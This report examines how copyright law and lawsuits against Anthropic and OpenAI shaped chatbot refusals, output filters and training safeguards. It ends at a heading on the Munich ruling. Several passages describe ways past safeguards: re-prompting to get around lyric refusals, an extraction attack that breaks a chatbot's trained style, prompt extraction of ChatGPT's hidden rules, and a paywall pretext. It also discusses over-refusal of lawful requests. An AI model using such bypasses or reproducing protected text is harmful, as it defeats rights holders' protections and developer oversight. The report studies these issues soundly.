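# How copyright liability has shaped refusals in language models

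## How copyright applies to chatbot text, and where a refusal comes from

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, much of which is covered by copyright, the law that gives authors control over the copying of their work. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. When someone asks for the full words of a recent song, a chatbot may politely decline and offer to describe the song instead. This is called a copyright refusal, in which the model declines to reproduce text because copyright protects or may protect it.

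Often the model could have supplied the words. Training can encode a specific text in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model can produce the text again. Researchers call this memorization. Regurgitation is output that repeats training text word for word or nearly so, and extraction means getting memorized text out of a model in order to measure it. Authors, newspapers and music publishers have sued developers over copied text, and developers have put safeguards in place to stop it. Refusals are one kind of safeguard. (Court papers often say "guardrail".)

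### Three acts that may infringe

In the United States, a copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and make derivative works such as translations. These rights cover the author's expression, but anyone may restate the facts and ideas in the work.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) separately considers three points at which these rights can apply to a chatbot. First, developers copy works for training when they download, convert and filter them and feed them to the model in batches. Hardly anyone who commented to the Office disputed that this is reproduction, but there is disagreement over whether the law excuses it.

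Whether the finished weights contain copies is much more contested. Google told the Office that no copy of the training data is present in a model, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers". The Office did not think this settled the matter. If a model outputs a near-copy of a training text that was not in the user's prompt, the text must be in the weights in some form. A JPEG file likewise stores a photograph as a list of coefficients. Still, the Office concluded that copying the weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question, which has to be shown work by work.

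Courts have split on whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's models were a reproduction, and that delivering them to a user was also a reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). That case is pending at the Higher Regional Court. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* contrasts the Munich ruling with a UK ruling on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which found that the model's weights store no protected works.

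The third act is the output, when the lyrics appear on the user's screen, and it is the only one of the three that a refusal prevents. A model that declines every request for a song was still trained on a copy of it and may still have the lyrics stored in its weights. A model can also copy text it hasn't memorized, because many chatbots search the web and paste the pages they find into the prompt.

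### Who is liable, and for how much

A party that makes an unlawful copy itself is a direct infringer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two doctrines that make one party liable for another's infringement. Vicarious liability applies to a party that profits directly from the infringement and has the power to stop it but does not, such as the owner of a venue where bands play songs without permission. Contributory liability applies to a party that intentionally brings about the infringement.

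All three theories can apply to a chatbot, depending on whether the developer or the user "makes" the copy. Music publishers pleaded all three against Anthropic, according to Knowing Machines' summary of the complaint, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2023). Contributory claims have since become harder to win. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held that an internet provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe. The provider must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to help AI companies whose users generate infringing material. Vicarious claims face a separate difficulty. An appeals court had earlier found that Cox did not profit directly from piracy, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, and many chatbot subscriptions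 also charge a flat fee. These obstacles make the direct claim, that the developer's own system made the copy, more important to plaintiffs.

The developer's main defense is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The statute, the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights*, mentions criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples and tells courts to consider four factors:

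1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the use takes, and how substantial that part is;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

A paid chatbot that prints an entire lyric looks weak on all four fair use factors. The use is commercial, a lyric is highly creative, the chatbot copies the whole work, and licensed lyric sites sell the same thing. Two lines quoted in a discussion of the song's rhyme scheme seem much easier to defend. But according to the official notes to the fair use section, printed in the U.S. Code (2008), the "endless variety of situations" rules out exact rules. The purpose matters as well as the text, so a teacher preparing a class and a person who wants free lyrics could type the same request and have different legal positions. Any refusal rule can therefore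 only approximate the legal test.

Developers have models refuse because the potential damages are large. *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proving a financial loss, and the court may award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was willful. Universal Music Group told the Copyright Office that the publishers' suit against Anthropic identified 500 instances in which a simple request produced nearly identical lyrics. If those were 500 separate songs and the publishers won on all of them, the award would be between $375,000 and $15 million, or up to $75 million for willful infringement. Books3, a pirated collection that some developers trained on, holds 196,640 books, and the minimum award for that many works would be about $147 million.

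Courts award statutory damages for each work infringed, however many copies the defendant made, so giving the same song to a thousand users does not increase the statutory award for that song. If a court held the training unlawful, refusing later requests would not reduce the number of works infringed. Refusals therefore limit statutory damages most when the training is lawful but the output would infringe.

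### Why models memorize some texts and not others

During training, a model predicts each next word in a passage, and its weights are adjusted to make the actual words more likely. The model usually learns general patterns of grammar, fact and style this way, but sometimes it memorizes the passage itself. The Copyright Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 on the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and it assigned each word after that a probability above 90%.

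Repetition in the training data contributes most to memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on the data with duplicates removed. Larger models memorize more, and longer prompts draw out more of the memorized text.

Those findings come largely from observing models after training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a text's repetition from that of its simplicity or fame. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment. They inserted book passages and other texts into training data at random, between zero and 256 times each, and trained otherwise matching models with and without the insertions. The same number of copies led to less memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens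 (words or parts of words) than in one of 100 billion. Memorization of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while passages confined to the last quarter were memorized best. Popular and obscure books, inserted equally often, were memorized to almost the same degree. That suggests famous texts are prone to memorization mainly because the web holds so many copies of them, although the largest of these models was small by commercial standards. Developers also increase repetition when they give favored sources, such as Wikipedia or books, extra weight in the training data.

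Most output is new text, because a model will rarely reproduce a long passage exactly unless it gives the right token a very high probability at every step. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate the chance of reproducing a passage by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If a model gives the right next token a 90% chance every time, it will complete a 50-token passage exactly about once in 200 attempts. To do so one time in three, it needs roughly 98% at every step. One of Meta's early Llama models reached that level on a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby* when the researchers gave it the opening words, which ordinary users seldom do. Few texts are memorized this well. Studies have found some whole books in the weights of particular models, but very little of most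 other books.

### Four places to intervene

A developer can act on the training data, on the model's trained behavior, on the instructions it receives, or on the text it produces.

Leaving works out of the training data, or removing duplicates from it, is the only one of these measures that reduces memorization at its source, and leaving works out also avoids some of the copying done for training. This has to happen before the expensive part of training, and it doesn't catch everything. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) points out that near-duplicates get through. A lyric with one line mistyped, for example, is a different string of characters. Even removing every exact copy may not be enough. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment designed to replicate a finding by Liu and colleagues that models can sometimes complete a text verbatim without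 having been trained on an exact copy. Leaving out everything under copyright creates a different problem, because older public-domain works prepare a model poorly for modern language.

A related option keeps the text in the training data but changes how the model learns from it. "Goldfish loss" skips some tokens when computing the training adjustments, so the model never learns a passage as a continuous sequence. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models trained this way, reports that their output overlapped no more with book passages repeated up to 128 times in training than with passages the models had never seen. It also cautions that repetitive, low-quality output can by itself lower the overlap score.

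After the main training, developers teach a model to refuse by training it further on examples of good answers. For lyrics, an example might pair a request for a whole song with a short refusal and an offer to discuss its themes. Human raters, or another model that applies written principles, can then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model generalizes from the examples, though imperfectly, so it can also refuse requests for songs that nobody listed. This training does not delete memorized lyrics from the model. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack by Nasr and colleagues that makes a chatbot stop responding in its trained style and yields up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as typical queries do.

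**The system prompt** is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on preventing copied output, tests one that tells the model not to repeat material in its context verbatim, and notes that the method depends on the model's compliance. A developer can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon without retraining the model, but they can be crude. When one user asked ChatGPT for its hidden instructions, it produced a rule against images in the style of artists whose latest work dates from after 1912. The Copyright Office, which reports the episode, says only that the prompt "appears" to have contained this rule.

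An output filter is software outside the model that checks text as it is generated and blocks matches with protected text. *SCOPE* compares several methods, including MemFree decoding, which keeps a compact index of short word sequences from copyrighted passages and steers the model away from completing any of them. A user can't prompt such a filter into allowing a match, because it compares strings and doesn't follow instructions. But it catches only exact matches, and building the index requires the protected text. It also can't distinguish a pirated chapter from a fair quotation.

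When a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta, Microsoft and Google have done, the weights reflect its data choices and refusal training but don't include its system prompt or output filter. Third parties can then weaken or remove the refusals through further training.

### Three requests

Suppose one user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a current hit, another for a poem published in the 19th century, and a third for a summary of a new novel. Under the developer's rule, the chatbot withholds the lyrics, recites the poem and writes the summary.

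| Layer | Current hit | 19th-century poem | Summary of a new novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Dropping lyric sites weakens recall, but lines quoted elsewhere remain | Removing duplicates may lead the model to misquote it | Without the novel, the summary rests on reviews |
| Refusal training | The model declines and offers to describe the song | The request resembles one for lyrics, so the model may decline | The model should answer, but may balk at a recent title |
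| System prompt | A ban on lyrics works if the model complies | A ban on reciting verse catches the poem too | An instruction to paraphrase briefly helps |
| Output filter | Stops indexed lyrics, misses altered lines | Stops the poem if the index includes a modern anthology that prints it | Lets the summary through, and a close paraphrase as well |

If the model supplies the lyrics, that is under-refusal, meaning that it reproduces a substantial protected passage that the developer's rule prohibits. If it refuses to supply the poem or the summary, or to proofread a user's own song, that is over-refusal, meaning that it declines a lawful request. Over-refusal is defined by what the law allows, but under-refusal is defined by the developer's rule, so a court might still find the particular use fair.

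Each request has a harder version. A recent English translation of a 19th-century French poem has its own copyright, so a model that judges copyright by the poet's dates will reproduce protected text. A summary that retells the novel scene by scene begins to resemble an abridgment, which the copyright owner has the right to control. If the hit song came out after training ended, the model hasn't memorized the lyrics, but it may invent some or find the real ones through a web search. Changing the training data doesn't affect what the search returns.

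Tightening any one layer tends to reduce leaks but increase mistaken refusals. Training on more refusal examples about songs means fewer leaked lyrics but more refused poems, unless the developer also trains on poems that the model should recite. A leaked lyric can cost the developer up to $150,000, while a user who is refused a poem has no claim under copyright law, so a developer that considered only its legal exposure would accept a great many refused poems.

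## Lawsuits over copied text and the safeguards that followed

The damages at stake give developers a reason to make models refuse, but they don't prove that lawsuits produced the refusals users now see. Court records from two American cases allow a closer look at that connection. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft over news articles that December. Anthropic and OpenAI have since had to give some account of which safeguards they had and when.

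The strongest evidence that a lawsuit caused a change is a court-approved duty to maintain a safeguard, because the developer must then keep it even if it would rather not. A company's own account of what it changed and why is weaker, since the company has its legal defense in mind. Timing alone is weaker still, because developers release new models every few months and some improvement would have followed almost any lawsuit. A safeguard that predates a lawsuit can't have resulted from it, although fear of being sued may still explain it.

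### Song lyrics: Concord v. Anthropic

Three groups of music publishers, Concord, Universal and ABKCO, filed suit in a federal court in Tennessee on October 18, 2023. Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) lists 500 songs and shows Claude's output beside the official lyrics for several. Simply asking for the lyrics to Katy Perry's "Roar" or Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive" produced a nearly complete copy.

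Other prompts did not ask for the lyrics of an existing song. According to the publishers, a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly produced most of Don McLean's "American Pie", which Claude introduced as its own work. A request for a poem in the style of Lynyrd Skynyrd produced "Sweet Home Alabama", and a request for the chords to a Johnny Cash song produced the words as well. These cases are harder to guard against because a request for a poem doesn't trigger a refusal in a model that has learned to decline requests for lyrics. The developer has to catch the copying in the output.

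Some of the copies also contained mistakes. Claude's copy of "Sweet Home Alabama" left out the verse about Neil Young, and its copy of "What a Wonderful World" had lines that aren't in the song. Mistakes like these make it harder for an output filter to match a copy to the original.

The most useful evidence for judging cause and effect is the publishers' own statement that Claude was already refusing some requests for lyrics when they sued. They had little interest in giving Anthropic credit for these refusals. They said Claude told users that supplying the lyrics would conflict with "copyright restrictions", and they took this as proof that Anthropic knew the copying was unlawful and could prevent it. They also alleged that Claude supplied the lyrics in most cases, and that entering the same prompt again was often enough to get past a refusal.

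A second attempt often worked, which suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse, directly or indirectly, and had no effective filter for these songs. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a weakly trained refusal can appear in one answer and be missing from the next. A filter that compared the output with stored lyrics would have been more consistent. The publishers also complained about Claude's "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic used in training. It discouraged illegal activity and favored respect for property rights, but it didn't mention copyright. Claude may have extended those general principles to lyrics, or Anthropic may have trained it on examples of lyric requests.

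Litigation could still have contributed to these refusals, despite their early date. By the end of 2023, copyright holders had filed more than a dozen suits against AI companies, according to Techdirt's *The NY Times Lawsuit Against OpenAI Would Open Up The NY Times* (2023). Some came before the publishers' suit, and Anthropic could have learned from a competitor's legal trouble.

On November 16, 2023, the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant while the case is pending. They wanted the court to make Anthropic "implement effective guardrails", according to *What Anthropic's deal with music publishers does and doesn't do*. The Tennessee court never ruled on the request, because in June 2024 it held that it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and transferred the case to the Northern District of California. The publishers renewed their motion there in August,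 this time asking the court to make Anthropic "maintain its already-implemented guardrails".

The new wording is good evidence that Anthropic strengthened Claude's safeguards in the nine months between the two motions, because the publishers had little reason to ask a court to preserve safeguards that didn't work. But the timing is the only evidence it gives that the lawsuit prompted the change. Anthropic also released new models in that period and may have improved their handling of lyrics along with much else.

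Judge Eumi Lee heard the renewed motion on November 25, 2024. She "strongly recommended" that the two sides agree on the guardrails, according to the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). They did, and she approved the agreement on January 2, 2025. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails on current models and apply consistent guardrails to the text inputs and outputs of future models and products. It may change how the guardrails work as long as the changes don't "materially diminish" their efficacy.

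While the case lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that Claude is producing their lyrics, in whole or in part, or derivative works based on their songs. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in detail, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it won't. The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly, and the court may enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means". Anthropic admitted no liability.

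Both sides described the guardrails as already in place. The stipulation required Anthropic to keep them and to extend them to future models. A spokesperson said that the company already had "numerous processes" to prevent infringement and that the agreement was consistent with its priorities, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic reaches agreement with music publishers over AI copyright dispute*. If so, the agreement changed little at first. It would matter more if Anthropic later decided that Claude was refusing too much.

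The terms make that kind of correction risky because they neither describe the guardrails nor set a test of their efficacy, so Anthropic can't know in advance how much loosening a judge would consider material. Making Claude refuse more often carries no such risk. The reporting procedure has no exception for fair use, so the publishers could complain about two lines quoted in an essay, although Anthropic could decline to act. Users have no equivalent procedure for reporting refusals of lawful requests.

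The publishers had also asked the court to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics. Anthropic argued that they hadn't shown irreparable harm, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*, and Lee denied the injunction in March 2025. That month she also dismissed some of the publishers' claims because they had not shown that users actually obtained copied lyrics from Claude, or that Anthropic knew or should have known of it, according to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She let the publishers amend their complaint.

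By then the litigation had limited Claude's output but not its training. The two sides could agree on output fairly easily. Refusing to recite lyrics probably costs Anthropic little business, whereas removing lyrics from the training data would have meant conceding the central issue in its fair use defense.

In 2026 both sides asked Lee for summary judgment, which decides points without a trial when the facts are not in real dispute. The publishers' March motion covered 499 songs. They argued that Claude had reproduced lyrics and generated distorted versions and substitutes, and that Anthropic had added copyright guardrails only after the suit. This account comes from PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks such cases. Anthropic replied in April that it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics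 and had later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also argued that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs. Anthropic said the publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims the night before it filed its brief. The Supreme Court had narrowed contributory liability in *Cox v. Sony* weeks earlier.

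The publishers' account is hard to reconcile with their own complaint, in which they described refusals that already existed. They may mean something narrower by "guardrails", such as filters. Anthropic's account fits the complaint better, but "long used" gives no date, and the company has an interest in appearing to have acted voluntarily. Most likely, Claude was trained to refuse before October 2023 but did so inconsistently, and had much more effective safeguards by August 2024.

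PayAuthors also notes that the publishers quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal. The publishers used the remark against the company, but it is also the most direct statement of motive on either side of the case. The stated motive is to obey the law, which applied to Anthropic before anyone sued.

The publishers answered Anthropic in August, arguing among other things that its guardrails proved it controlled Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). At a hearing on October 21, Lee appeared open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing on October 30, she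 called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by the end of October.

Those categories affect what Claude ought to refuse. If a mash-up of several songs is fair use, a guardrail that blocks it blocks lawful output. Yet the stipulation lets the publishers report derivative works as failures, and a mash-up might count as a derivative work. Anthropic has to set its rule before it knows what the judge will consider fair use.

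### News articles: New York Times v. OpenAI

The Times filed its suit on December 27, 2023. It claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had trained their models on copyrighted articles, as Metz reported in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'* (2024). Exhibit J, filed with the complaint, gave examples of ChatGPT output that copied Times articles. In one example in the complaint itself, a user got the first paragraph of an article without any special technique, by telling ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking the article and asking for the paragraph.

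OpenAI (2024) answered on January 8 in a post titled *OpenAI and journalism*. It called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was working to "drive to zero". OpenAI wrote that the Times's examples seemed to come from years-old articles that had spread across other websites, and that the newspaper appeared to have "intentionally manipulated" its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. It said that even with such prompts, its models don't typically behave as the Times suggested, and inferred that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts.

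Much of this explanation fits research on memorization, which has found that models memorize repeated texts best and reproduce more of them when given longer prompts. But it mainly concerns how often models copy text, and OpenAI didn't deny that they do. The parties were still fighting over the prompts in March 2026, more than two years later. OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs used for Exhibit J, and for permission to question a Times consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Those records could show how many attempts failed before some succeeded.

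The dispute also shows a weakness in refusals. Someone can paste in the opening of a protected article and let the model continue without naming the work, so the request may not resemble those the model has learned to decline. As with the poem that turned into "Sweet Home Alabama", the developer needs some check on the output.

OpenAI had safeguards before the Times sued. In January 2024, twelve days after the suit, it wrote that it had measures in place to limit memorization and prevent regurgitation, and that its recent models had already made "much progress" in resisting attempts to extract training data. The suit was too recent to have produced that progress. OpenAI also wrote that it had taken down a ChatGPT feature in July 2023, immediately after learning that the feature could reproduce "real-time content in unintended ways", which was a problem of copying live content rather than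 of memorization.

The July withdrawal came five months before the suit, but a publisher can also put pressure on a developer while deciding whether to sign a contract. OpenAI was seeking partnerships with news organizations, which gave it a reason to keep publishers happy. Its talks with the Times over displaying the paper's reporting in ChatGPT continued until December 19. OpenAI says that during those talks the Times mentioned seeing some regurgitation but refused to share examples.

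### Project Giraffe

Much of what is public about OpenAI's later safeguards comes from a dispute over one witness in a copyright case. OpenAI claims that Project Giraffe, its internal work on limiting copied output, develops ways to keep models from inadvertently regurgitating copyrighted works, according to *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for 'hazy recollections'* (2026) in the New York Daily News, which is itself a plaintiff. The plaintiffs describe the project as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs, as Moreno reported in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (2026). Each description suits the side that gives it. "Inadvertently" fits the account of regurgitation as a rare bug, while a company trying to identify infringing outputs presumably knows that its models produce some.

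In January 2026, John Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had written some of the project's code, testified as the company's representative. Such a witness's answers bind the company, so it has to prepare the witness to report what the whole organization knows. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition*, found that OpenAI hadn't done so. Monaco had prepared for two to five hours and had interviewed nobody. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang noted that the parties had agreed to another three and a half hours of questioning, and warned that sanctions could include treating some answers as admissions by OpenAI.

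In the testimony that Wang quotes, Monaco called Giraffe "a long-running project with a lot of people working on it". Besides himself, he named his colleagues Michael Lampe, Lilian Weng and Vik Goel, and "various folks from our legal team". The project has its own code repository and a running document of meeting notes. OpenAI also keeps figures on "filter hits", so at least part of the project is an output filter whose matches the company counts.

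Monaco couldn't estimate how many evaluations of the filter OpenAI had run, or determine whether the filter included Times articles. He could describe its contents only as "the first few sentences of" something redacted in the public version of the order. The redaction leaves it unclear whether OpenAI stores only the openings of protected texts. If it does, the filter would stop ChatGPT from reciting an article from the beginning but could miss a passage from the middle. This might be a reasonable compromise, because a person who wants a free copy of an article will usually want the beginning.

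In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over two collections of 78 million and 10 million chat logs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the regurgitation of protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This makes them valuable to the plaintiffs, because once a filter is running, ordinary logs contain only the copying that got past it. A copyright owner who sues later may find little evidence of copying, even if the model has memorized just as much.

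OpenAI has not said publicly when the filter began. Weng left the company in November 2024, so the project was probably under way by then. The Times had sued almost a year earlier, so Giraffe could have started before or after the lawsuit. The legal team's involvement suggests that OpenAI was thinking about liability, but not necessarily because of the Times's suit, since lawyers also advise companies on claims that nobody has brought yet.

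Monaco testified again in April. In July, the Times, the Daily News and other news outlets asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of hiding important evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). Their motion, quoted in *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), alleges that the second round of questioning exposed a "two-year effort" to conceal OpenAI's ability to search its training data and output logs for their articles. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI could have checked how often its models copied the Times while it maintained that such copying was rare. Outsiders can't easily judge the allegation because the public version of the deposition is largely redacted, as The New York Times (2026) acknowledged in reporting on its own case.

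On October 23, 2026, OpenAI opposed the news publishers' motion for partial summary judgment, arguing that training on articles was transformative and that verbatim output is rare (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The court had not ruled by the start of November. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). If a court found that OpenAI had infringed all of them and counted each separately, the minimum statutory award of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

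### How strong the causal evidence is

| Change | Date | Evidence on the cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude refuses some requests for lyrics | Before October 2023 | The publishers described the refusals in their complaint | Predates the suit |
| OpenAI takes down a ChatGPT feature | July 2023 | OpenAI wrote that it acted on learning of the copying | Predates the suit |
| OpenAI makes its models harder to extract text from | By January 2024 | OpenAI's reply to the Times, twelve days after the suit | Company statement; mostly predates the suit |
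| Anthropic strengthens its guardrails | Probably between November 2023 and August 2024 | The publishers changed their request from "implement" to "maintain" | Timing, though Anthropic confirms the change itself |
| Anthropic must keep its guardrails and extend them to new models | From January 2025 | The judge recommended and approved the agreement, and can enforce it | Court-approved duty |
| OpenAI adds an output filter | Not public | OpenAI's lawyers took part in Project Giraffe | Too little to grade |

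Both companies had safeguards before these plaintiffs sued them, so copyright law itself is a more likely explanation for the refusals than the lawsuits. Claude's early refusals mentioned copyright, and Amodei said that models shouldn't output protected text because doing so is illegal. A developer can read the statute and estimate its exposure before anyone sues. The lawsuits seem to have had more effect on how reliable the safeguards became and, in Anthropic's case, on whether the company could later relax them.

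Developers also have non-legal reasons to prevent regurgitation. OpenAI describes memorization as a failure of the learning process, because it wants models to apply concepts to new problems. That could explain why a developer removes duplicates from its training data, but not why a chatbot would decline a direct request for lyrics when it could give an accurate answer that is useful to the user. Legal risk and the wish to stay on good terms with publishers are more plausible motives for such refusals.

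Two cases aren't enough to separate these influences well, particularly since both defendants were releasing new models throughout. A better test would compare how often a model refuses requests for text from owners who have sued its developer and for equally protected text from owners who haven't, before and after the suit. Internal records would be better still. The Giraffe meeting notes may well show when OpenAI began work on the filter and what it was responding to, but they are not public, and Monaco, who reviewed them for his testimony, could barely describe them.

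## How courts and regulators weigh safeguards against copying

In the United States, effective safeguards against copying can reduce a developer's legal risk in two ways. They keep copies from reaching users, which leaves fewer outputs to sue over, and they make the copying done for training easier to defend as fair use. But copyright owners can bring claims that don't depend on a chatbot's output, and some have tried to use safeguards as evidence against the companies that built them.

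### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether a company may train a language model on books without permission. Both companies won on that question, and both judges gave some weight to how little of the books' text the models reproduced for users.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites or bought and scanned, then used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, assumes, as the authors claimed, that the trained models had memorized their books almost word for word. But Anthropic had placed software between users and the model to filter both prompts and answers, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup compared this software to the limits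 on Google's book search, which shows only snippets so that nobody can use it to read a whole book. He held that training was transformative, "spectacularly so", and that it was fair use. If training required copies inside the model, he wrote, those copies served the same transformative purpose.

The ruling is limited evidence that Anthropic's filter worked, because the authors challenged only the training and nobody tested the filter in the case. In the same federal district, music publishers were alleging that Claude had reproduced hundreds of lyrics. Alsup noted that the authors "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs. He also left open whether a developer may keep copies of protected works for a filter to check outputs against, because neither side asked him to rule on it.

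In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Because Llama's weights are public, Meta couldn't rely on an output filter. It had instead trained the models further to keep them from reproducing certain texts, and it called these measures "mitigations".

In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts how experts for both sides tested whether Meta's Llama models would reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model regurgitate its training data, and could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests of the Llama model most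 prone to regurgitation, and testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that Llama couldn't generate enough of their text "to matter".

The evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta* is better than the record in *Bartz* because the opposing sides' experts largely agreed. The US Copyright Office's short summary of the case states that Llama did not regurgitate any works, but the order describes passages of up to 50 words, or two or three sentences. The finding covers only the books of thirteen authors. Models memorize a few books far better than the rest, so the same tests might give a different result for one of those books.

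Chhabria rejected one argument against Meta because of the lack of copied text in its model's output, but he thought the authors had overlooked a better one. A model trained on romance novels can produce large numbers of new ones, which may take sales from the originals even if they copy no sentences. He expected this harm, called market dilution, to make unlicensed training illegal in many cases, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no evidence of it. Alsup had dismissed the same concern by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Refusing to recite books does not prevent market dilution, so if Chhabria's view prevails, safeguards against copying will give developers less legal protection than they seemed to after *Bartz*.

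The Copyright Office also considered safeguards in its May 2025 report on AI training. Developers usually copy whole works, which counts against them under the third fair use factor. The Office reasoned that this copying should count less heavily when effective limits stop their models from giving protected text to the public. Because the limits must be effective, a refusal that users can get past by repeating the prompt would presumably help the developer little. The report doesn't bind courts, and the Office treated safeguards as one consideration among many.

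Soon after *Bartz*, Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025), a law firm's note to AI developers, recommended "robust output filtering and monitoring" because the absence of infringing outputs was central to the fair use finding. The case therefore gives developers a reason to install safeguards even if nobody has complained about their outputs, since preventing infringing outputs may protect their much larger investment in training.

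### Claims that a refusal cannot answer

Anthropic's filter did not help it with the other half of *Bartz*. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and kept them in a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to settle with the authors for $1.5 billion. The infringement took place when Anthropic acquired the books, so it did not matter whether Claude ever quoted them.

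The music publishers' second suit against Anthropic, filed in January 2026, also focuses on how the company got its data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*, the publishers allege that Anthropic copied lyrics by downloading them from pirate libraries, and they seek more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. The maximum statutory award is $150,000 per song, or $3 billion for 20,000 songs. The downloading claim would remain even if Anthropic's models always refused to recite lyrics.

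A developer can also lose a copyright case over training even if its product never shows users the copied text. Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research startup, used material from its competitor Westlaw to train a search tool. The tool showed users court opinions, which are in the public domain, but not Westlaw's summaries. A trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defense in 2025, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company in 2026. The appeals court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to try its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. A company that trains a general chatbot can argue that its case is different because Ross built a direct substitute for the product it copied from. That argument would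 be less convincing from a company that trains on news articles and then offers a news service.

### Lyrics in the weights: the Munich ruling

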